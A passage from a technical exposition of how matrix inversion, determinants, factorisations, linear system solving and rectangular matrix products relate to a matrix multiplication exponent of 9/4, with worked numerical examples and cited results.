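        ( -S⁻¹CA⁻¹              S⁻¹     )
```

For example, the matrix with rows (2, 3) and (4, 7) has single numbers as blocks, so A⁻¹ = 1/2 and S = 7 − 4·(1/2)·3 = 1. The formula gives the inverse, with rows (3.5, −1.5) and (−2, 1).

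For larger blocks, the algorithm inverts A and S by calling itself. It also needs six multiplications of half-size matrices: A⁻¹B, CA⁻¹, the product of C with A⁻¹B, and then A⁻¹B·S⁻¹, S⁻¹·CA⁻¹ and A⁻¹B·S⁻¹CA⁻¹. Suppose that multiplying n × n matrices takes c·n^(9/4) operations. (Strictly, the exponent is 9/4 + γ for an arbitrarily small γ, but this changes nothing below.) Apart from additions, the cost of inversion then satisfies

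I(n) = 2·I(n/2) + 6c·(n/2)^(9/4).

*Lecture 20* (Oliveira, 2025) solves this recurrence for general ω. The six products at the top level take about 1.26·c·n^(9/4) operations. The next level has twice as many products, but each takes 2^(9/4), or about 4.76, times fewer operations, so the level's total is about 0.42 times that of the level above. This ratio holds at every level, so the geometric series sums to 1.26/(1 − 0.42), or about 2.2. Inverting a matrix thus takes at most about 2.2 times as many operations as multiplying two of the same size, plus lower-order terms. With the schoolbook exponent of 3, the factor is exactly 1.

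The formula fails if A is singular, which can happen even when M is invertible. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) is its own inverse, but its leading entry is 0. This doesn't affect the exponent of arithmetic circuits, because the input entries are independent variables, and a block of independent variables is invertible. A program that has to invert every invertible matrix needs another way to handle a singular A.

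Over the complex numbers, Holtz and Shomron use the identity M⁻¹ = M*(MM*)⁻¹, where M* is the conjugate transpose of M. The matrix MM* is positive definite, which means that x*MM*x is positive for every nonzero vector x. Its leading block and its Schur complement are also positive definite, so every block the recursion inverts is nonsingular. Using the identity requires two extra matrix multiplications.

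This fails over finite fields, where a sum of nonzero squares can be zero. Modulo 2, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) is invertible, but multiplying it by its transpose gives a matrix with leading entry 1 + 1 = 0. The LUP factorisation described below instead permutes the columns to make the leading blocks invertible, which works over every field.

Rounding errors do not raise the exponent of matrix multiplication above 9/4. Holtz and Shomron cite a theorem that for every η > 0 there is a multiplication algorithm with O(n^(ω+η)) operations whose rounding errors grow only like a fixed power of n. Inversion through MM* is more sensitive to rounding, because forming this product squares the condition number, the factor by which inversion can magnify relative errors in the input. A badly conditioned matrix may then need about twice as many digits.

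### Removing the divisions

OpenAI's Lean proof of ω = 9/4 covers only circuits without divisions, but an inversion circuit has to divide, since even the 1 × 1 matrix (x) has inverse 1/x. Strassen's power series expansion extends the result to circuits with divisions, as it did for multiplication.

Take any circuit that inverts N × N matrices with s nonscalar operations, and choose a fixed invertible matrix P for which none of its divisors is zero. Now apply the circuit to P + FP, where the entries of F are variables. The inverse is a power series in F:

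(P + FP)⁻¹ = P⁻¹(I + F)⁻¹ = P⁻¹ − P⁻¹F + P⁻¹F² − …

The quadratic part is F² times a fixed matrix. Multiplying by a fixed matrix takes only scalar operations, so a circuit that extracts the quadratic part also squares F.

To extract it, we split every intermediate result g into a constant part g₀, a linear part g₁ and a quadratic part g₂, and discard everything of higher degree. If g is a quotient u/v, then gv = u. Comparing terms of the same degree gives

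- g₀ = u₀/v₀
- g₁ = (u₁ − g₀v₁)/v₀
- g₂ = (u₂ − g₀v₂ − g₁v₁)/v₀

Here v₀ and g₀ are fixed elements of the field, so the only nonscalar operation is the product g₁v₁. A multiplication g = uv also requires only one nonscalar product, u₁v₁. The new circuit therefore squares an N × N matrix with at most s nonscalar multiplications and no divisions, a form the Lean theorem covers.

The earlier bound for squaring thus also holds for inversion, which takes at least (N/2)^(9/4)/2 nonscalar operations for even N. This bound is about 2.5 times the one from the block matrix X, and it holds for every inversion circuit, including those that divide by zero on X.

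The method requires a matrix P for which no divisor is zero. Such a P always exists over an infinite field, because a nonzero polynomial cannot vanish everywhere. Over a finite field some nonzero polynomials do vanish everywhere, such as x² + x modulo 2, but we can again move to a larger, infinite field, such as the fractions of polynomials in a new variable t. The lower bound for inversion therefore holds over every field.

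### The bound for actual matrices

An inversion circuit needs at least N² nonscalar operations because it has N² different outputs. The block-matrix bound exceeds N² only when N^(1/4) > 2·3^(9/4), that is, when N > 16·3⁹ = 314,928. The bound from squaring exceeds N² when N > 16·2⁹ = 8,192.

| N | Block matrix, (N/3)^(9/4)/2 | Squaring, (N/2)^(9/4)/2 | Number of outputs, N² | Gaussian elimination, about N³ |
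|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 357,771 | 890,862 | 1,440,000 | 1.7 × 10^9 |
| 12,000 | 6.4 × 10^7 | 1.6 × 10^8 | 1.4 × 10^8 | 1.7 × 10^12 |
| 1,200,000 | 2.0 × 10^12 | 5.0 × 10^12 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1.7 × 10^18 |

For a matrix with 1,200 rows, the value of ω does not improve on the trivial bound. Even at 1.2 million rows, the better of the two new bounds is only 3.5 times the number of outputs. The change from 314,928 to 8,192 comes entirely from a more efficient reduction, and the exponent is the same in both.

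### The determinant and its derivatives

The recursive inversion algorithm also gives the determinant, because det M = det A · det S. If we apply this identity down to blocks of size 1, the determinant is the product of the N numbers that the algorithm inverts. In the example above, these numbers are 2 and 1, so the determinant is 2. Computing the product takes N − 1 further multiplications, so the exponent for computing the determinant is at most 9/4.

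The exponent of the determinant is also at least 9/4, which is more surprising because the determinant is a single number, while a matrix product has n² entries. The proof again uses the Baur–Strassen theorem, by which the complexity of computing a polynomial and all its partial derivatives is at most three times that of computing the polynomial alone.

The proof goes through the circuit backwards. For each intermediate result h, let h′ be the derivative of the final output with respect to h, so that h′ = 1 for the output itself. If the circuit computes h = uv, then h contributes h′v to u′ and h′u to v′. If it computes h = u/v, then h contributes h′/v to u′ and −(h′/v)·h to v′. If a value is used several times, its derivative is the sum of the contributions from each use. Each nonscalar operation in the original circuit therefore requires at most two more, and additions require none. Computing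 the N² derivatives of a determinant separately would multiply the number of operations by about N².

This example uses elimination to compute the determinant of the matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d). The values are for a = 2, b = 3, c = 4 and d = 7, and the derivatives are computed starting from the last row.

| Step | Value | Derivative of the determinant with respect to it |
|---|---|---|
| p = c/a | 2 | q′·b = −6 |
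| q = p·b | 6 | −s′ = −2 |
| s = d − q | 1 | a = 2 |
| det = a·s | 2 | 1 |

These give the derivatives with respect to the four inputs. The derivative is s′ = 2 for d, q′·p = −4 for b, and p′/a = −3 for c. The entry a appears in two steps, so its derivative is the sum of s = 1 from the last step and −(−3)·2 = 6 from the first, which is 7. The whole computation takes seven nonscalar operations, three forwards and four backwards, which is within the theorem's bound of nine.

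The four derivatives are the entries of the original matrix, rearranged, with two signs changed. In general, as Oliveira explains, the derivative of det M with respect to the entry M_ij is the determinant of M without row i and column j, with a plus or minus sign. It also equals det M times the entry of M⁻¹ in row j and column i. Placing the derivative for each M_ij in row j and column i gives the matrix with rows (7, −3) and (−4, 2), and dividing by the determinant, 2, gives the same inverse as before.

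For the block matrix X not even this division is necessary, because X is triangular with ones on the diagonal and its determinant is 1. Its derivatives with respect to the entries in the lower left block are simply the entries of AB. If a circuit computes the determinant of N × N matrices with s nonscalar operations, we can thus multiply matrices of size N/3 with at most 3s, which gives

s ≥ (N/3)^(9/4)/6.

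As with inversion, the circuit may divide by zero on X. The same expansion around a matrix P repairs this without changing the bound.

### Determinants without division

Unlike the inverse, the determinant is a polynomial in the entries, so one can compute it without division. This is useful for matrices over rings such as the integers modulo 12, where division is often impossible. The exponent for computing the determinant without division is still open.

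Strassen's method works, but it takes many operations. It replaces M with I + t(M − I), which is the identity for t = 0 and M for t = 1. Every divisor in the elimination is then 1 plus multiples of t, and its reciprocal is a power series in t. Terms up to degree two were enough for the matrix product, but the determinant has degree N, so each intermediate result now has N + 1 coefficients. Multiplying two such series takes about N operations, which brings the total to N^(13/4).

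*On a fast and nearly division-free algorithm for the characteristic polynomial* (2020) reviews the alternatives. Cofactor expansion needs no divisions, but its operation count grows like N!, so it is mainly of interest up to N = 4 and for sparse symbolic matrices. The Faddeev–Leverrier algorithm uses roughly N matrix multiplications, so it again takes about N^(13/4) operations, and it divides by the integers up to N.

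A division-free algorithm from 2004 takes N^2.697 operations. Its exponent is ω + (1 − α)/(ω² − (2 + α)ω + 2), evaluated with the values of ω and α known at the time. Here α is the largest k for which multiplying an N × N^k matrix by an N^k × N matrix takes N² operations. Amanov and colleagues proved that α is at least 1/2. With α = 1/2 and ω = 9/4, the formula gives 2.598. The lower bound of 9/4 applies with or without divisions, so the exponent for division-free circuits lies between 2.25 and 2.598.

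### Factorisations, null spaces and rank

The other standard problems of linear algebra also reduce to matrix multiplication. Of the problems below, rank is the only one to which matrix multiplication is not known to reduce.

| Problem | Why the exponent is at most 9/4 | Why it is at least 9/4 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUP factorisation | recursion on the rows | it gives the determinant | exactly 9/4 |
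| Reduced echelon form | block elimination | it gives the inverse | exactly 9/4 |
| Basis of the null space | echelon form | Bürgisser, Karpinski and Lickteig's theorem | exactly 9/4 |
| Characteristic polynomial | repeated squaring | its constant term is the determinant, up to sign | exactly 9/4 |
| Rank | echelon form | no reduction known | at most 9/4 |

An LUP factorisation writes a matrix as a product LUP, where L is lower triangular with ones on the diagonal, U is upper triangular and P permutes the columns. Bunch and Hopcroft found a recursive algorithm for it in 1974. It factorises the top half of the rows, uses the result to eliminate the corresponding columns from the bottom half, and then factorises what remains of the bottom half. Besides the two recursive calls, it inverts one triangular matrix and does a few matrix multiplications. The recursion ends at single rows, where a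 permutation moves a nonzero entry to the front, so the algorithm works even if leading blocks are singular, as long as the rows are linearly independent. For m × n matrices with m ≤ n, the time is n·m^(5/4).

Inverting the three factors and multiplying the results gives the inverse of the original matrix. The factorisation also gives the determinant, which is the product of the diagonal entries of U, with a sign that depends on P. This takes N − 1 extra multiplications, so the exponent of an LUP algorithm cannot be below 9/4.

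A matrix is in reduced echelon form if the first nonzero entry of each row is 1, lies further right than the one in the row above, and is the only nonzero entry in its column, with any zero rows at the bottom. Row operations bring every matrix into exactly one such form. If M is invertible, the reduced echelon form of (M I) is (I M⁻¹), so computing it is at least as hard as inversion. For the other direction, Dumas and Pernet (2012), in *Computational linear algebra over finite fields*, start from the PLE decomposition, a product of a permutation P, a lower triangular matrix L and an echelon matrix E that exists even if the rows are dependent. Computing it for an m × n matrix of rank r takes time m·n·r^(1/4), which is n^(9/4) when m, n and r are equal.

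The null space of a matrix consists of the vectors that the matrix sends to zero. One can read off a basis from the matrix's reduced echelon form. A natural candidate for a lower bound is the matrix formed by the first two block rows of X, (I A 0) and (0 I B). If a vector with parts x, y and z is in its null space, then y = −Bz and x = −Ay = ABz. The columns of the matrix with blocks AB, −B and I, stacked vertically, therefore form a basis that contains the product AB.

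But an algorithm may return a different basis, with blocks ABZ, −BZ and Z for any invertible Z. Recovering AB then requires multiplying by Z⁻¹, which is as much work as computing AB. *Some Computational Problems in Linear Algebra as Hard as Matrix Multiplication* (Bürgisser, Karpinski and Lickteig, 1991) proved that this freedom does not help. Its model is the computation tree, an arithmetic circuit that can also branch. If multiplying n × n matrices takes M_n operations, computing a basis of the kernel takes at least a·M_n − b, for some positive constant a and some constant b. The paper proved bounds of the same form for finding an invertible matrix that transforms a given symmetric matrix to diagonal form, and for finding a sparse representation of a matrix. In 1991 the best explicit lower bound this gave was a constant times n². The proof that ω = 9/4 raises it to n^(9/4) for all these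 problems.

The characteristic polynomial of an N×N matrix M is det(tI − M), and its roots are the eigenvalues of M. Its constant term is the determinant of M up to sign, so the lower bound for the determinant applies. Walter Keller-Gehrig found a matching upper bound in 1985. From a vector v, his algorithm computes v, Mv, M²v, … up to M^N·v. Multiplying the first two vectors by M² gives the next two, multiplying the first four by M⁴ gives the next four, and so on. This takes about log N squarings and log N further matrix products, whereas computing the vectors one at a time would take about N³ operations.

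If the first N vectors are independent, M^N·v is a combination of them, and its coefficients determine the characteristic polynomial. In the example with rows (2, 3) and (4, 7), v = (1, 0) gives Mv = (2, 4) and M²v = (16, 36) = 9·Mv − 2·v. The characteristic polynomial is therefore t² − 9t + 2, and its constant term is the determinant. Some matrices, such as the identity, have no suitable v. For these, the algorithm combines several starting vectors. The factor log N does not affect the exponent. In 2021, Vincent Neiger and Clément Pernet removed it with a deterministic algorithm that works over every field.

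The rank is the number of nonzero rows in the echelon form, so computing it takes time at most N^(9/4). If the rank r is small, a randomised algorithm by Cheung, Kwok and Lau needs only about N² + r^(9/4) operations. Nobody has shown how to use a rank algorithm to multiply matrices. The Baur–Strassen theorem does not help, because the rank is not a polynomial in the matrix entries. It equals N for almost every N × N matrix.

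Over an infinite field, a branching program that decides whether an N × N matrix has rank N must compute some polynomial that is zero on all singular matrices, and every such polynomial is a multiple of the determinant. However, some multiple might take fewer operations to compute than the determinant itself, in which case the determinant's lower bound would not apply to deciding whether the rank is N. Solving a single linear system also has an upper bound of 9/4 on its exponent and no matching lower bound.

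## Solving a single linear system

To solve Ax = b for one right-hand side b, we can compute an LUP factorisation of the n × n matrix A in time n^(9/4), then solve two triangular systems in about n² further operations. The exponent is therefore at most 9/4, but the best proven lower bound is the trivial 2, since A has n² entries. *Optimal Fine-grained Hardness of Approximation of Linear Equations* (Bafna and Vyas, 2021) notes that solving linear systems reduces to matrix multiplication, but that no reduction is known in the other direction. The proof that ω = 9/4 does not supply one. *Solving Linear Systems in Õ(mn log(κ/ε)) Bit Operations* (Kelner, September 2026) still names factorisation as the fastest known method for dense matrices.

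### Three attempts at a lower bound

Solving a linear system with n right-hand sides is equivalent to inverting a matrix, so its exponent is exactly 9/4. A solver for r right-hand sides can multiply an n × n matrix A by an n × r matrix B. The matrix with block rows (I, A) and (0, I) has an inverse with block rows (I, −A) and (0, I), so if the right-hand sides are the columns of a block 0 above B, the solution is −AB above B. For r = 1, AB is a matrix-vector product, which takes only n² multiplications. Because α is at least 1/2, the exponent of the product stays at 2 for r up to √n, so this reduction gives no lower bound with an exponent above 2 for systems with so few right-hand sides.

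Cramer's rule gives another reduction. Let A_k be the top left k × k block of A, and solve A_k·x = e_k, where e_k has a 1 in the last position and zeros elsewhere. The last entry of x is det A_(k−1) / det A_k. The product of the reciprocals of these entries for k = 1, …, n is det A, because the other determinants cancel. For the matrix with rows (2, 3) and (4, 7), the last entries are 1/2 and 1, so the determinant is 2·1 = 2.

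Computing one determinant this way takes n solutions. If each solution takes time n^c, the determinant takes time n^(1+c), so 1 + c must be at least 9/4. That gives c ≥ 5/4, which is weaker than the trivial bound.

The Baur–Strassen theorem worked for the determinant because the determinant's derivatives give the whole inverse. For a linear system, consider a fixed linear combination uᵀx of the entries of the solution. Its derivative with respect to A_ij is −y_i·x_j, where y solves the transposed system Aᵀy = u. The n² derivatives form a rank-one matrix determined by x and y, so computing them gives us only the solution of one more system. Differentiating a linear combination of these derivatives gives a matrix of rank at most two.

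### Hardness under a conjecture

Bafna and Vyas conjectured that computing the rank of an n × n matrix takes time n^ω. If so, solving a linear system even very roughly also takes time n^ω, up to logarithmic factors. They measured the error of x as the length of Ax − b divided by the length of b, so x = 0 has error 1 for every system. The result applies to any algorithm that guarantees an error of at most 1 − 1/n^100.

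The proof starts from the fact that computing the rank is equivalent to deciding whether a system has a solution. An unsolvable system can be very close to solvable, so a randomised reduction first widens the gap between solvable and unsolvable systems enough for even a low-accuracy solver to tell them apart. The result also holds on the word RAM, under the corresponding conjecture. With ω = 9/4, the conjectured time is n^(9/4). The main evidence for the conjecture is that no one has found a faster rank algorithm. Such an algorithm would also speed up finding maximum matchings in graphs.

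Some dense systems are easier to solve. *Approaching Optimality for Solving Dense Linear Systems with Low-Rank Structure* (Dereziński and Sidford, 2025) gives a randomised algorithm for matrices whose singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors in perpendicular directions, all have similar size except for the k largest. The algorithm finds a very accurate approximate solution in time n² + k^ω if the condition number κ (the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value) is at most a fixed power of n. With ω = 9/4, this time is n² for k up to n^(8/9), or about n^0.889, compared with n^0.843 under the August bound on ω. A lower bound of the same form holds if solving a general k × k system takes time k^ω.

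Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng found an even faster algorithm for graph Laplacians, matrices with the vertex degrees of a graph on the diagonal and −1 for every edge. It takes time nearly proportional to the number of nonzero entries. Kyng and Zhang showed in *Hardness Results for Structured Linear Systems* (2017) that extending such algorithms to slightly larger families of matrices would give fast algorithms for all real linear systems.

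### Sparse systems and Wiedemann's method

If A has z nonzero entries, multiplying it by a vector takes about z operations. In 1986 Douglas Wiedemann showed how to solve a linear system over a finite field using little more than such multiplications.

His algorithm computes b, Ab, A²b and so on, and takes the dot product of each with a random vector u. The resulting numbers satisfy a linear recurrence of length at most n, which the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm finds from the first 2n of them in about n² operations. If the field is large enough, the vectors satisfy the same recurrence with high probability. Solving the recurrence for b gives x.

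For example, we can use the matrix from above with b = (1, 0) and u = (1, 0), working in ordinary fractions instead of a finite field. The first four numbers are 1, 2, 16 and 140. Each number from the third on is 9 times the previous one minus 2 times the one before that, since 16 = 18 − 2 and 140 = 144 − 4. The same relation holds for the vectors, so A²b = 9Ab − 2b. Rearranging gives b = A(9b − Ab)/2, so the solution is x = (9b − Ab)/2 = (3.5, −2).

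The total is about n·z field operations, which is less than n^(9/4) if z is below n^(5/4) and about n² if each row has only a few nonzero entries.

Over the real numbers, the conjugate gradient method of 1952 achieves the same count, but only with exact arithmetic. Kelner explains that the exact intermediate values can need a number of bits proportional to n, which raises the time for a sparse system to about n³. Rounding them removes the guarantee that n iterations suffice.

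With moderate precision, the method takes about √κ·log(1/ε) iterations to reach error ε on a symmetric positive definite matrix. For a general matrix we can solve AᵀAx = Aᵀb, but AᵀA has condition number κ², so the number of iterations rises to about κ·log(1/ε). Dereziński, Epperly and Meyer (2026), in *The matrix-vector complexity of Ax=b*, proved that this is optimal up to a constant factor in the worst case for algorithms that use A only by multiplying vectors by A and Aᵀ. (The bound applies while it is below about n, since n products are enough to read off all of A.)

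### Block Krylov methods

*Solving Sparse Linear Systems Faster than Matrix Multiplication* (Peng and Vempala, 2020) gave the first method asymptotically faster than dense factorisation for poorly conditioned sparse systems. Like the earlier work of Eberly, Giesbrecht and colleagues over finite fields, the method starts from many vectors instead of one.

1. Replace A by a scaled version of AᵀA and add tiny random numbers in a few places, so that no two eigenvalues coincide. Call the result T. There is no need to compute AᵀA, since we can multiply a vector by A and then by Aᵀ.
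2. Choose a sparse random matrix G with n rows and s columns. Compute G, TG, T²G, …, T^(m−1)G and put them side by side in a matrix K, where ms is slightly less than n. The entries grow exponentially with m and need about m words each, so this takes time n·z·m.
3. Compute the matrix (TK)ᵀ(TK), which consists of m² blocks of size s × s. The block in position (i, j) is GᵀT^(i+j)G. It depends only on i + j, so there are only 2m − 1 different blocks. Because G has about m³ nonzero entries per column, this step takes time n²m³.
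4. Prepare a fast solver for this matrix by a form of block elimination that exploits the repetition. It takes about m operations on s × s blocks, again with numbers of about m words. The time is m²·s^ω, which is n^(9/4)/m^(1/4).
5. Add a few dense random columns to K so that its columns span the whole space, and find x as a combination of them.

A larger m makes the blocks smaller but the numbers longer. For z close to n, the best m satisfies n²m³ = n^(9/4)/m^(1/4), so m = n^(1/13). The total time is then n^(2+3/13) = n^(29/13), or about n^2.231. This matches Peng and Vempala's general exponent (5ω − 4)/(ω + 1), which is below ω whenever ω > 2.

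Most of their proof concerns precision. Over a finite field, K only needs to be invertible, but over the real numbers an invertible K can be so close to singular that rounding errors spoil the result. Peng and Vempala ruled this out only for fairly dense G, which is where the m³ comes from.

*Matrix anti-concentration inequalities with applications* (Nie, 2021) proved a better bound on the smallest singular value of K. With this bound, about m nonzero entries per column are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and the term n²m³ disappears. Balancing n·z·m against n^(9/4)/m^(1/4) then gives a total of n²·z^(1/5), or n^2.2 for z close to n. The new exponents for rectangular products do not directly lower this total. As *On Symmetric Factorizations of Hankel Matrices* (2023) explains, the step that contains ω uses fast Fourier transforms to reduce the work to products of square s × s blocks.

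### Exact solutions over the rationals

If A and b have integer entries, the entries of the exact solution x are fractions. By Cramer's rule, each is a ratio of two determinants, which can have about n·log n bits even if the entries of A are small. Writing down x may therefore take about n² bits, up to a log factor. Gaussian elimination with exact fractions would use numbers as long as the entries of x in most of its steps.

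In 1982 John Dixon avoided this by computing the solution one digit at a time, in base p for a prime p that does not divide det A. His algorithm first computes C, the inverse of A modulo p. The lowest digits of x are x₀ = Cb mod p. Since Ax₀ and b agree modulo p, the vector b₁ = (b − Ax₀)/p has integer entries, and applying the same step to b₁ gives the next digits. In absolute value, the entries of b₁, b₂ and so on never exceed the larger of the largest entry of |b| and the largest row sum of |A|, so each step needs only short numbers.

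For our example with p = 5, C has rows (1, 1) and (3, 1), and three steps give the digits (1, 3), (3, 4) and (2, 4). The first coordinate is 1 + 3·5 + 2·25 = 66 modulo 125. To turn this into a fraction, we run Euclid's algorithm on 125 and 66, which leaves the remainders 59 and 7. Since 7 = 2·66 − 125, the fraction 7/2 equals 66 modulo 125. No other fraction with numerator and denominator of at most 7 equals 66 modulo 125, because the cross products of two different fractions that agree modulo 125 differ by a nonzero multiple of 125, and here they differ by at most 98.

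Dixon's algorithm needs about n digits, and for a dense matrix each digit takes n² operations, so the total is n³. In 2005, Arne Storjohann replaced most of this work with matrix multiplication and reduced the time to n^ω, which is now n^(9/4). On the word RAM, solving one system exactly is faster than inverting the matrix exactly, because the inverse has n² entries of about n·log n bits each, and writing them down can take about n³ bits.

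### Sparse systems in time n²

Kelner found a way to use Dixon's algorithm for approximate solutions of sparse systems. Applied directly, it would be slow because C is usually dense even if A is sparse. Kelner instead chooses a large power of two, R, and solves (RA + I)y = b exactly. Modulo R the matrix RA + I is just I, so C = I and the algorithm needs no inversion. Each step takes the remainders of the current vector b_i modulo R as digits x_i and then computes

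b_(i+1) = (b_i − x_i)/R − Ax_i,

which requires only one product with the sparse matrix A. After 6n + 2 steps there are enough digits to recover y.

The vector x = Ry is an exact solution of the system with A replaced by A + I/R. Its error Ax − b equals −y, whose length is at most ε times that of b if R is at least 2κ/ε. If κ is unknown, the algorithm can double the number of bits of R until y is short enough.

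If the input entries are short, this deterministic algorithm takes n·z·log(κ/ε) bit operations, up to logarithmic factors. For sparse matrices with κ and 1/ε at most a fixed power of n, the bound becomes n² up to logarithmic factors, and it does not depend on ω.

| Method for real systems with z close to n | Time for general z | Exponent with ω < 2.371177 | Exponent with ω = 9/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
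| Factorisation | n^ω | 2.371 | 2.25 |
| Peng and Vempala | the larger of n²·z^(1/5) and n^(29/13), for ω = 9/4 | 2.330 | 2.231 |
| Nie | n²·z^(1/5), for ω = 9/4 | 2.271 | 2.2 |
| Kelner | n·z | 2 | 2 |

The new value of ω made the two block Krylov algorithms faster, but Kelner's algorithm was already faster than both. For z above n^(5/4), factorisation is again faster. If computing the rank of a sparse matrix takes time n², as Bafna and Vyas also conjectured, then approximating the solution of a sparse system does too, at least without a bound on κ.

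A running time of n² is consistent with ω = 9/4, because the theorem gives no lower bound of n^(9/4) for a single right-hand side, even if A is dense. Its lower bound for problems such as inversion applies to circuits in which all n² matrix entries are independent variables, while a sparse matrix may have only a few free entries per row. Kelner's algorithm also returns an approximation, in time that grows with log(κ/ε), and it uses remainders and Euclid's algorithm, which arithmetic circuits lack. Using it to invert A would take time n³, since it would have to run once for each of n right-hand sides.

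### Rounding errors in fast multiplication

Fast matrix multiplication can lose small entries of the product that the schoolbook method computes accurately. This already happens with Strassen's method. Take A₁₁ = 1, A₁₂ = 0, B₁₂ = 10^−20 and B₂₂ = 1. The correct value of C₁₂ is 10^−20. Strassen's method computes it as A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂) + (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂. In 16-digit arithmetic, B₁₂ − B₂₂ rounds to −1, so the result is −1 + 1 = 0.

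The error is tiny compared with the largest entries of the matrices, but the small entry is completely wrong. Webb Miller showed in 1975 that algorithms built from additions, subtractions and multiplications need n³ multiplications to keep every entry free of such errors. Fast algorithms can therefore guarantee accuracy only relative to the largest entries of the matrices.

This weaker guarantee is enough for solving linear systems. Rounding errors in fast multiplication grow only polynomially in n, so O(log n) extra bits of precision compensate for them.

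James Demmel, Ioana Dumitriu and Olga Holtz proved in 2007 that factorisation and inversion based on fast multiplication can be made stable as well. For a system with B-bit entries and condition number κ, Kelner gives the resulting solution time as n^ω·(B + log(1/ε) + log κ), up to logarithmic factors. A system with κ = 10^10 therefore needs only about 33 more bits than one with κ = 1, and the exponent of n is 9/4 for both.

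## Products of rectangular matrices

Multiplying an n × n matrix by a vector takes n² operations, and multiplying it by another n × n matrix takes n^(9/4). Many algorithms need products between these extremes, and their running times depend on how the exponent varies with the shape of the matrices.

For real numbers a, b, c ≥ 0, let ω(a,b,c) be the exponent for multiplying an n^a × n^b matrix by an n^b × n^c matrix, with dimensions rounded up to whole numbers. The square case is ω(1,1,1) = ω, and we write ω(k) for ω(1,k,1), the exponent for multiplying an n × n^k matrix by an n^k × n matrix. If n = 10,000 and k = 1/2, the matrices are 10,000 × 100 and 100 × 10,000. The schoolbook method then uses 10^10 = n^2.5 multiplications, while the product has 10^8 = n² entries. The dual exponent α is the largest k for which ω(k) = 2, meaning that multiplying the matrices takes hardly longer than writing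 down the result.

The exponent ω(a,b,c) does not depend on the order of a, b and c. The proof uses the sum of A_ij·B_jk·C_ki over all i, j and k, the same polynomial that adds up weighted triangles in a graph. The coefficient of C_ki is the (i,k) entry of AB, so an algorithm of Strassen's type that computes AB with r products writes the polynomial as a sum of r terms, each the product of one linear combination from A, one from B and one from C. The coefficients of the entries of A give BC, so BC can also be computed with r products. Hence ω(a,b,c) = ω(b,c,a), and transposing the matrices gives ω(a,b,c) = ω(c,b,a). Multiplying an n × n matrix by one with √n columns therefore has the same exponent as the 10,000 × 100 example.

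We can therefore assume a ≥ b ≥ c. The largest of the three matrices (two inputs and one output) then has n^(a+b) entries, which gives the size bound ω(a,b,c) ≥ a + b.

### The bounds of October 2026

A week after OpenAI's proof of ω ≤ 9/4, Uznański (2026), in *Rectangular matrix multiplication from polynomial products*, extended it to every shape. He credits the proofs and the text to GPT-6.1, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and takes responsibility for them after reading and analysing the note in full. For a ≥ b ≥ c:

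- if c(a+b) ≤ ab, then ω(a,b,c) = a + b
- if c(a+b) > ab, then ω(a,b,c) ≤ (ab + bc + ca)²/(4abc)

The first line is an equality because the algorithm reaches the size bound. Uznański's version holds over fields of characteristic zero, such as the rational, real and complex numbers. Amanov and colleagues proved the same bounds over every field.

For a = b = c = 1 the second formula gives 9/4. For an n × n^k matrix times an n^k × n matrix, the bounds become

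- ω(k) = 2 for k ≤ 1/2
- ω(k) ≤ 1 + k + 1/(4k) for k ≥ 1/2

so α is at least 1/2. The laser method had reached only 0.321334, and OpenAI's September preprint had raised this to 0.465 over the complex numbers. At n = 1,000,000 the value 0.321334 corresponds to an inner dimension of about 85, and 1/2 corresponds to 1,000. Replacing n by n² doubles every exponent, so an n² × n matrix times an n × n² matrix takes n⁴ operations, as many as the product has entries. For long inner dimensions the curve stays close to the size bound of 1 + k. At k = 2 it gives 25/8, so the difference is 1/8.

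The theorem also covers products with three different dimensions. If 1 ≥ b ≥ c, then ω(1,b,c) = 1 + b for all c up to b/(1+b). The laser method had shown this only for c up to 0.321334·b. Multiplying an n × n^(1/2) matrix by an n^(1/2) × n^(1/3) matrix therefore takes n^(3/2) operations, which is the number of entries in the first matrix. According to Doğan and colleagues, Song independently studied such asymmetric products over arbitrary fields and obtained lower bounds on α and its asymmetric counterparts, while Filmus obtained the same rectangular upper bounds by a different method.

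### Three parameters for each spectral point

The proof uses spectral points, the invariants in Strassen's theory of tensors, to measure the size of a computation. A spectral point assigns every tensor a number that is 1 for a single multiplication, adds over independent computations, multiplies when one computation is nested inside another, and cannot increase when one computation reduces to another. Vrana and Zuiddam (2026), in *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected*, explain how Strassen's duality theorem uses these invariants to turn the search for the smallest number of products into a search for the largest value of a spectral point. These two quantities are equal in the limit of many nested copies.

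The product of a u × v matrix and a v × w matrix nests three simpler computations: a column of length u times a number, a dot product of two vectors of length v, and a number times a row of length w. A spectral point assigns them the sizes u^p₁, v^p₂ and w^p₃ for some p₁, p₂ and p₃ between 0 and 1. The exponent ω(a,b,c) is therefore the largest value of

a·p₁ + b·p₂ + c·p₃

over all triples that come from spectral points. Counting the entries of the output is one spectral point. There are u·w of them, so its triple is (1, 0, 1), which gives the lower bound a + c. If (1, 1, 1) also occurred, the schoolbook method would be optimal.

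An upper bound has to exclude triples with large entries. Uznański proved that every triple satisfies

arccos √p₁ + arccos √p₂ + arccos √p₃ ≥ 90°.

For (1, 0, 1) the angles are 0°, 90° and 0°, which sum to 90°, the minimum allowed. If the three parameters are equal, each angle is at least 30°, so each parameter is at most cos² 30° = 3/4 and their sum is at most 9/4.

The angles come from polynomial multiplication. OpenAI's proof of the square bound used one function for all three orientations of a polynomial product. Uznański treated the orientations separately because they play different roles when the matrices are rectangular. Fix a spectral point with positive parameters, and let g(r, s) be the size it assigns to the product of two polynomials with r and s coefficients, rescaled for long polynomials so that doubling both lengths doubles g. Let p₁ and p₂ be the parameters for the positions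 of the first and second polynomials.

1. If a computation splits into parts that share the first polynomial, then g^(1/p₁) for the whole is at least the sum over the parts. This is the step that Li calls the untwisting lemma. A number times a vector of length s shows why the power is right, since its size is s^p₁ and the power 1/p₁ turns this back into s.
2. For r = 1, it follows that g^(1/p₁) is a concave function of s. It approaches a straight line and lies between L·s and L·(s + c₁₂), for some slope L and offset c₁₂. The second polynomial can occupy either of the other two positions, which gives two offsets for the same L. The tripling relation shows that the sum R of the two functions satisfies R(3s + 1) ≥ 3R(s). Repeating this gives R(s) ≤ L·(2s + 1), so the two offsets add up to at most 1.
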